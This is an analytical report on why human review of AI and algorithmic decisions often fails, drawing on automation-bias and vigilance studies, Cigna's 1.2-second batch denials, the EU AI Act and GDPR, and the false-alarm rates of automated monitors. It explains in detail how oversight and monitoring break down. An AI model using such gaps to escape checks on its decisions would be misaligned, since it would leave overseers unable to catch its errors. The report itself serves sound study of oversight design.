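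The participants' confidence may explain this. As the AI got worse, those who judged first became less sure of their own unaided answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI, partly because they had been told it was 96% accurate. Given that figure, their self-doubt was quite reasonable. If someone who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is right in about 86% of those disagreements. But the number of disagreements should have worried participants. Such a person would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten, but would have disagreed with the AI in the last block on about eight in ten.

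The study has several limits. Schlicker and colleagues call the participants physicians, but 37.5% were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Experience didn't affect the results, but 11 is too few to settle the matter. Everyone completed the blocks in the same order, so fatigue or practice could have affected the results, although participants' steady unaided accuracy is evidence against this. The team also edited the AI's recommendations by hand to produce the planned error rates. A real fault would probably be subtler than a fall in accuracy from 90% to zero within 40 recordings, and harder to notice. On the other hand, doctors in a clinic could catch errors by examining the patient and checking vital signs, which participants couldn't do.

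### Automation bias

Schlicker and colleagues name automation bias as one possible reason participants accepted wrong recommendations. It lowers the hit rate because a reviewer who accepts the machine's suggestion instead of examining the case won't find the evidence against it. Human-factors researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale while a supposed AI product suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

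| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of these mammograms correctly. Accuracy fell partly because the radiologists lost a helpful suggestion and partly because a wrong one misled them, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

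Doctors do better in some other tasks. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught about three quarters of the errors but accepted the rest, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of all cases.

Some of this variation may be due to how hard the answers are to check. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, users defer to an algorithm more when they find it harder to verify the output independently. Junior trainees and non-specialists also agree with wrong outputs more often. Explanations don't reliably prevent this, and they occasionally increase trust in a wrong recommendation.

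Language models could make automation bias worse because they present wrong answers as fluently as right ones. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomized trial of how doctors handle faulty advice from ChatGPT. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered evaluating its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the team planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

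*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial's results. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave an average score of 84.9% to doctors with error-free advice and 73.3% to those with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed-advice group had wrong advice on only half of its cases, so if the whole loss fell on those cases, their scores dropped by about 28 points on average.

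The doctors had received training and no one made them use the advice, so ignorance or compulsion is unlikely to explain the result. Doctors with flawed advice did worse than doctors with good advice, but the trial had no group without AI, so it's unclear whether they did worse than they would have on their own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors and a newer model, found that showing accuracy ratings beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points, so the loss is at least partly avoidable.

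### Rejecting good and bad advice alike

Reviewers can also reject machine decisions too often. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

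Some professionals chose alone, and others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "fair" AI ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" AI used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The team told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, where a coin toss would give 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by always following whichever AI they had.

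Professionals without an AI favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair AI did not favour women but still favoured Germans. Those with the generic AI favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three conditions.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the low rate at which they followed the grades. But they still followed the generic AI often enough to shift the results against women. For oversight, which advice they rejected matters more than how much. They overrode the AI often, but no more often when they knew it might discriminate. In signal detection terms, they had a low threshold for overriding the AI and little sensitivity to the fault that oversight was meant to catch.

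Some of this may reflect how they understood their job. In interviews, 13 of the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A company that wants its staff to block discriminatory recommendations probably has to tell them to do it.

The experiment was also quite artificial because professionals judged applicants on six characteristics without meeting them. The fair AI was fair only in that it left out gender and nationality, but the American health-care software left out race and still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

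### Rare errors and lapses of attention

In most of these studies, the machine is wrong far more often than a working system would be. The AI was wrong on half of the heart sounds, and the suggested grade was wrong on 30% of the later mammograms. In the benefits office, the model is wrong on 2% of claims.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect stubborn and says it also affects radiologists,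 airport screeners and drivers.

These are all visual tasks, and a benefits claim is mostly text and numbers, so the exact figures may not carry over, but there is a general reason to expect a similar effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect in terms of shifts in the response threshold, and some shift makes sense for anyone who wants to be right as often as possible. If half of all decisions were wrong, the best threshold for the reviewers with a sensitivity of 1.9 would catch 83% of the errors. If 2% were wrong, it would catch 14%, even with the same eyesight and effort, because a suspicious-looking claim would usually be correct.

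A low hit rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is lazy, and an office shouldn't expect the hit rate from an experiment full of errors in its own work. If the office tells reviewers that a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, they can lower their threshold for flagging a decision and catch more errors, but the office then needs a way to deal with the false alarms that takes little effort.

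Some of the effect is less rational. When the answer is nearly always "nothing here", people can get into the habit of giving it before they have looked properly. A caseworker who has approved 49 correct decisions in a row may well approve the fiftieth without checking it properly.

Attention also fades over time. Human-factors researchers call this the vigilance decrement, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as a decline in detection as signals become rarer and people watch for longer. The experiments behind it don't match every kind of review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in classic vigilance studies watch for brief signals, while a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. A caseworker who must approve each letter is more like the radiologist. A caseworker who has until five o'clock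 to stop a letter is somewhat closer to the vigilance experiments, because she can miss the deadline if her mind wanders.

Noticing an error can bring people's attention back, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants checked the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Some tasks failed visibly, and others contained silent defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, so the finding is only suggestive. If it holds up, noticing one error would probably do little to help reviewers at the benefits office catch the next, because an average of 49 correct decisions separate them.

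Participants also often felt highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's result didn't correct this. An office therefore can't learn much about its hit rate by asking reviewers how well they are doing.

### When people add accuracy

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

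Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers and largely different studies. They found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Agreement with the earlier analysis makes the result more credible, although most experiments in both sets are probably better evidence about advice than about oversight. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is not quite the same as looking for its mistakes.

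The difference between tasks that people do better and tasks that AI does better is more useful than the averages. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together beat either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. On bird photographs, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%.

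The AI's error rate, p, was 27% in both tasks, so the break-even condition was the same. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never spoiled a correct answer. On the hotel reviews, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. This seems right, and it is a problem for offices that buy a model because it outperforms their staff, since those staff are poorly placed to correct it, at least if they work from the same information.

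People can catch a wrong decision when they have information the model lacks. The benefits model receives a row of numbers, but a caseworker who phones the claimant may learn that the payslips are missing because the claimant is a self-employed cleaner, who has a tax return instead. The caseworker can be right about that claim even if the model is more accurate across 10,000 claims. None of the experiments here tested this directly, though the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews saw their own value in judging an applicant's specific situation.

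People also catch mistakes better when the machine's answer is easy to check. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a letter T among many Ls, and a mock AI drew boxes around possible targets. People did better with the boxes than without them, even when the boxes were right only half the time. Finding a T in a crowded image takes a while, but checking whether a box contains one takes only a moment. By contrast, a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis may have to redo much of the reasoning.

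People can also limit the damage when a machine breaks down. In the heart-sound study, participants corrected more than half of the errors of an AI that was always wrong, although most of them never reported a problem. Suppose a faulty update makes the benefits model wrong on 30% of claims. Reviewers with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catch 1,800 of the 3,000 errors and introduce 350 new ones, leaving 1,550. That is 1,450 fewer errors than the model would make alone, whereas in a normal week the same reviewers add a net 370.

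On those figures, review does more good than harm only if the model breaks in more than about one week in five, and few offices would keep a model that unreliable. But the number of claims reviewers flag is useful even when their reversals do harm. They flag 610 claims in a normal week and 2,150 in the bad one, so a supervisor who counts the flags could see that something had gone wrong even if none of the reviewers had noticed.

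## When human review becomes a formality, and what the law requires

The doctors in the trial of faulty ChatGPT advice had over twelve minutes per case and were free to ignore the advice. Reviewers at work often have much less time, and their managers may not want them to disagree with the machine. Under those conditions, a capable and conscientious person can end up approving almost everything.

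### Forty-three seconds per claim

Suppose that a proper check of a benefits claim takes five minutes. That is long enough to open the documents and compare them with the form, but not to phone the claimant. Checking all 10,000 weekly claims would take

10,000 × 5 minutes = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours.

At 40 hours a week each, the office would need 21 full-time reviewers, but it has three. Together they have 120 hours a week, or 43 seconds per claim if they never take a break or attend a meeting.

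The office can still truthfully say that a person looks at every decision. But a reviewer with 43 seconds has to rely on what is already on her screen, which is mostly the data the model used. She won't open the self-employed cleaner's tax return, so she can't find anything there that the model didn't use.

In the same 120 hours, the three reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 1,440 claims, or about one in seven. At that pace, they could check all 400 weekly refusals of self-employed people in 33 hours. The office would then have to admit that nobody reviews most of its decisions, which may be why some offices prefer to look quickly at every decision.

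Disagreeing with the model takes time too. Suppose a reviewer can approve a decision with one click but has to spend ten minutes writing a justification to overturn it. Reviewers with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flag 610 claims a week. Writing those up takes 102 hours, which leaves 18 hours to look at 10,000 claims, or less than seven seconds each. Reviewers would probably start flagging fewer claims long before they were that short of time, without anyone telling them to.

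### Cigna's batch denials

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a review process of this kind at Cigna, an American health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the software turned the claim down and sent it to a doctor to sign. PxDx used a list rather than a machine-learning model, but the doctors' job was much like reviewing a model's decisions.

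According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, enough to keep 30 doctors busy full-time for those two months.

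The doctors' speed was essential to the savings. Processing an ordinary denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small bills without reviewing them. In 2014 its officials considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that Cigna would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real medical review of each claim would have cost more than that. Cigna added the test. It also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

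Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. One patient who appealed was a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna had refused to cover. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. If claimants in the benefits office appealed at the same 5% rate, the office would hear from six of the 120 people it wrongly refuses each week.

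Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care by the time of the review. The records are strong evidence that the doctors weren't exercising medical judgement, since nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds, but much weaker evidence about how many denials were wrong. The former executive who built the system said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny.

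According to ProPublica, a congressional committee noted that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans within the American public health programme for older people) are overturned. But that figure covers requests for approval before treatment, not PxDx, and people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed and dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead*, 2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment (InsuranceNewsNet, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*).

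The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. That month they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), asking the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to request class certification, which would allow them to sue on behalf of everyone affected. Under the existing schedule, the trial is set for 30 November 2027. More than three years after the California suit began, the court has not decided whether signing denials in batches was lawful. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

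### Incentives and authority

Even a reviewer with enough time can have good reasons not to use it. When the benefits office's reviewers flag 610 claims, only 120 of the decisions are wrong. A manager who audits their overrides will find that four out of five are mistakes, and may reasonably tell them to override less. If a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal, her answer matches the model's and the claimant probably won't appeal, so nobody is likely to notice. Approving is therefore safer for the reviewer than overriding, even though it leaves most of the risk with the claimant. The EDPS also warns that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it was right.

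An office could improve these incentives by scoring its reviewers on both kinds of mistake, but it would need an audit like the one of 800 claims to find the right answers for a sample. It will probably measure speed instead, because it can get that from the computer log.

Some overseers can see a problem but have no authority to fix it. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, used an algorithm to standardise grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review, Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements.

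Other reviewers have the authority to overrule a system but seldom use it. In 2017, police in Durham, in northern England, began using HART, a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. The EDPS describes this as automation bias and recommends that organisations presume a process is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

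That is a sensible precaution, but a high agreement rate doesn't show that reviewers have stopped thinking. A perfect reviewer in the benefits office would agree with the model 98% of the time, because the model is right 98% of the time. A reviewer who overturned 2% of decisions at random would have the same agreement rate but would be useless. The way to tell them apart is to check which decisions each one overturned.

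### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers also have to be good enough at the task to recognise a wrong answer, and they may get worse at it once a machine does most of the work. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight suspected growths on the screen. After that, the centres used the AI for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

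Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it had stayed the same, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the later group. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

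The main objection is that the study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Critics pointed to workload. The centres performed 795 of these colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. The patients may also have differed, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

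The colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, a lower rate than the same centres had before they introduced any AI. Since this kind of software is meant to raise detection, the result suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors were busier. The doctors may also have lost more skill than the software made up for, or the drop may be due to chance.

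The study is relevant to oversight because a doctor who finds fewer growths on her own will presumably notice fewer of the ones the software misses, though it didn't measure how often doctors caught the software's mistakes. It makes loss of skill a plausible risk but doesn't establish it. Three months of data also can't show whether the loss lasts, or whether doctors recover once they know about it.

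In the benefits office, the greater risk may be with new staff. An experienced caseworker might lose some skill, but someone hired after the model arrived may never have decided a claim without first seeing a score. The office could have caseworkers decide a few claims each week without the model, though a busy manager is likely to cut this practice.

### What the AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.

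Article 26 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them "the necessary support". It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

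These duties address some of the ways review becomes a formality. A manager who forbids overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service, would deprive reviewers of the authority that Article 26 requires. The two articles are much vaguer about workload. They set no minimum time per case, maximum caseload or minimum hit rate. A reviewer given 43 seconds per claim could argue that she lacks "necessary support" and that people can't "effectively" oversee a system at that pace. Her employer could reply that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. The reviewer seems to have the better argument, but she would have to persuade a regulator without a numerical standard to cite.

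Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest of the requirements. The doctors in the ChatGPT trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but those who received flawed advice still did worse than the others. Providers can easily tell reviewers about the bias and document that they did so, and some will probably do little else.

### Later dates and an unfinished standard

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The main reasons given in the regulation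 are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

The Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the new date, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office with a model already running could therefore keep its three overworked reviewers for almost four more years without breaching Article 26. A bank that never significantly changes its credit model has no deadline. Whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change may matter a lot, because most models eventually need retraining.

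The Omnibus also weakens a general duty on training. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to take measures to support that knowledge, and the new text explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers be competent.

The missing details are supposed to come from a European standard. Once the EU officially recognises it, a provider that follows it can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Early drafts of EN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, and *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), published in February by the German engineering association VDE, still described it that way. The standards bodies have since split it up. By May, Part 1 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness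 framework* (2026) dealt only with logging. Human oversight is now in Part 3, prEN 18229-3, which DIN, the German standards body, published as a draft on 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October.

The table of contents that DIN published suggests that the drafters know about the practical problems. It has headings for the time within which an overseer must react, for "overload and conflict", and for testing for automation bias. It also sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring, with a separate heading for systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. A duty to test for automation bias could improve on a duty to be aware of it, if the test counts how many planted errors people catch. How useful the final standard is on workload will depend largely on whether it gives regulators something they can measure, such as a maximum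 number of cases per hour.

International guidance is on the way as well. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) was open for comment until February 2026.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 covers any automated processing, including a simple matching list like PxDx, which the AI Act probably wouldn't count as AI.

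Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For contract and consent, the organisation must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This only helps people who ask, so if just 5% do, as Cigna expected of its patients, most wrong decisions will stand.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation might escape the rule by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They expect human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, which means the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A European insurer whose doctors signed 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly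 fail this test. A reviewer with 43 seconds and no access to the claimant's documents would probably fail it too, though her employer would have a better case.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a related loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in general terms because it considered the details a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. But the lender didn't know how the score worked, so the applicant couldn't have got an explanation from anyone.

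The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. The test is how much the score determines the outcome, rather than who signs the letter. But the Court didn't say how strong the influence has to be, and frequent agreement is a crude measure of influence, because careful reviewers of an accurate model would also agree with it almost every time. The ruling also doesn't fit the benefits office exactly, because SCHUFA sold its scores to others, whereas the office calculates its own scores and makes its own decisions. The main question for the office is therefore whether the reviewer's involvement is meaningful.

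In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Heavier reliance on a profiling score therefore makes it harder to call the reviewer's involvement meaningful.

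The Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or what her employer must give her, although ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement. It also allows solely automated decisions more widely than before, as long as organisations tell people about the decisions and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A British office might therefore drop a token review and openly automate its decisions. That would be more honest, and it could leave claimants better off if the reviewers had been adding errors.

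A bill that California's legislature passed in 2025 was more specific about what a reviewer needs. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to gather and consider other relevant information, such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files and the employee's actual work. The governor vetoed the bill that October, but the state enacted a law on firing decisions in September 2026. Requiring other information was a good idea because it would have made reviewers look for facts that the system might not have.

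### Green's objection

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks most laws of this kind rest on a mistake. His 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveys 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. Others emphasise that officials must keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, or require human input to be "meaningful". Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

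Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies require. He cites research showing that people follow bad advice from algorithms and often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. He notes that policymakers rarely offer evidence that oversight works, and when they discuss research, they usually mention its limits.

In his view, this makes the policies harmful as well as useless. A government that would hesitate to let a faulty algorithm decide alone can adopt it if a person reviews its decisions, and people feel safer than they should. Vendors and agencies can also shift the blame for failures onto junior staff. In the benefits office, managers might decide that a model is too risky to use alone because a fifth of its refusals of self-employed people are wrong, then approve it because reviewers will check its decisions. If the office reverses every decision the reviewers flag,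 the review could nearly triple the number of errors.

Green is mostly right about the evidence, including much of what researchers have published since. But his claim that people can't reliably perform any of the desired oversight functions is a bit too strong. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI together beat either alone on tasks where people alone did better than the AI. Green could reply that the policies don't distinguish between such tasks and the rest. They call for a human reviewer whether or not she is good at catching the algorithm's mistakes.

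### Proving oversight before adoption

Green proposes that governments adopt what he calls institutional oversight, rather than ban algorithms or let them decide alone. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency shouldn't use it, even with human oversight. The agency would also have to show evidence that its planned oversight will work and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It would then publish the justification, and couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

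Amsterdam did some of this with Smart Check, but went ahead with the pilot even though its Participation Council wanted the project dropped. Green's proposal would have required public approval before the city used the model on real applicants.

Gathering the evidence would take a lot of work. A trial with 1,000 benefits claims would include only about 20 wrong decisions, so a measured hit rate of 60% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. To get within five percentage points, the office would need about 400 wrong decisions, which means checking 20,000 claims, or two weeks' worth, and establishing the right answer for each. The office could save effort by planting known errors, but reviewers might behave differently if they noticed. Reviewers would also need to work at their normal pace of 43 seconds per claim, because a trial that gave them five minutes would reveal little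 about their usual performance.

The proposal also puts the burden of proof on the new tool and not on the people it would assist or replace. If unaided caseworkers got 400 claims wrong each week and the model alone would get 200 wrong, each month spent proving that the oversight works would mean about 870 more wrong decisions. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can be more accurate than officials, but he is more worried about agencies that adopt bad ones. Given Robodebt, that is understandable. But the agency should also have to measure its existing process, because otherwise it can't know whether the tool would be better or worse.

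A more direct reply to Green is that the law can improve the conditions that lead reviewers to fail. Many reviewers do badly because they lack time, information or permission to disagree, and their employers could give them all three. Article 26 gives a reviewer legal grounds to demand support. Cigna's patients can sue over 1.2-second reviews partly because California requires insurers to investigate claims in a "thorough, fair and objective" way. If the state did not require human review, the patients would have much weaker grounds to sue.

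The Cigna case also shows how slowly such duties take effect. The company adopted PxDx more than a decade before the reporting, and a former official who helped conceive it said that Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. Better conditions may not be enough anyway. Few of the participants who judged heart sounds noticed that their AI kept getting worse, although nobody was pressing them to agree with it. Accuracy ratings beside the advice did help the doctors in the follow-up to the ChatGPT trial, though. The law can probably make reviewers better, but nobody can tell in advance whether they will be good enough to reduce errors.

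The two positions are therefore more compatible than they seem. A duty to test oversight before relying on it would itself be a legal duty, and one could read it into the word "effectively" in Article 14. But the AI Act currently mainly requires providers to show that people could oversee the system, and deployers to appoint suitable people to do so. It doesn't clearly require anyone to find out how many wrong decisions those people catch.

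## What automated monitoring tools can and cannot detect

Three reviewers who spend five minutes on each claim can check 1,440 of the benefits office's 10,000 weekly decisions. Software can check all of them, faster than people can and without tiring, so it applies the same test to the last claim on Friday as to the first on Monday. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues that when systems make millions of decisions an hour, AI has to do the monitoring while people set the rules. He is right that nobody can read that many decisions, but the article gives no figures on how many wrong ones the monitors find.

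### Why half the alarms can be false

Suppose that an automated monitor at the benefits office has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Each week it raises

200 × 0.90 = 180 true alarms

9,800 × 0.02 = 196 false alarms.

More than half of the 376 alarms are false, although this monitor is much better than the reviewers who catch 60% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of the correct decisions. If the office automatically reversed every decision that set off an alarm, it would have 216 errors instead of 200. But the alarms still narrow the search. At five minutes each, a person could check them all in about 31 hours a week, and only 20 wrong decisions remain among the 9,624 that raised no alarm.

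The proportion of false alarms depends on how often the model is wrong. The same monitor gives these results for 10,000 decisions:

| Wrong decisions | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 200 (2%) | 180 | 196 | 48% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 45 | 199 | 18% |

If engineers improve the model, a larger share of the monitor's alarms will be false, even if the monitor stays the same, because the model makes fewer errors to detect. Staff who find that four alarms in five are false may well start to ignore them. A buyer therefore needs to know the monitor's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and the model's error rate.

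### Fixed rules and limits

The simplest monitors compare a value with a limit that someone set. The value may come from one claim, such as a household size of zero, or be a count, such as the number of refusals this week. If it falls outside the limit, the software blocks the claim or sends an alert. Such rules are inexpensive, and anyone can see why an alarm went off.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 AI algorithms that process medical images and together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails technicians when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory, and raises an alert when a scan comes from a new model of scanner or has a value outside the range seen before. Staff also look at weekly control charts, which plot a count over time with limits based on its past variation.

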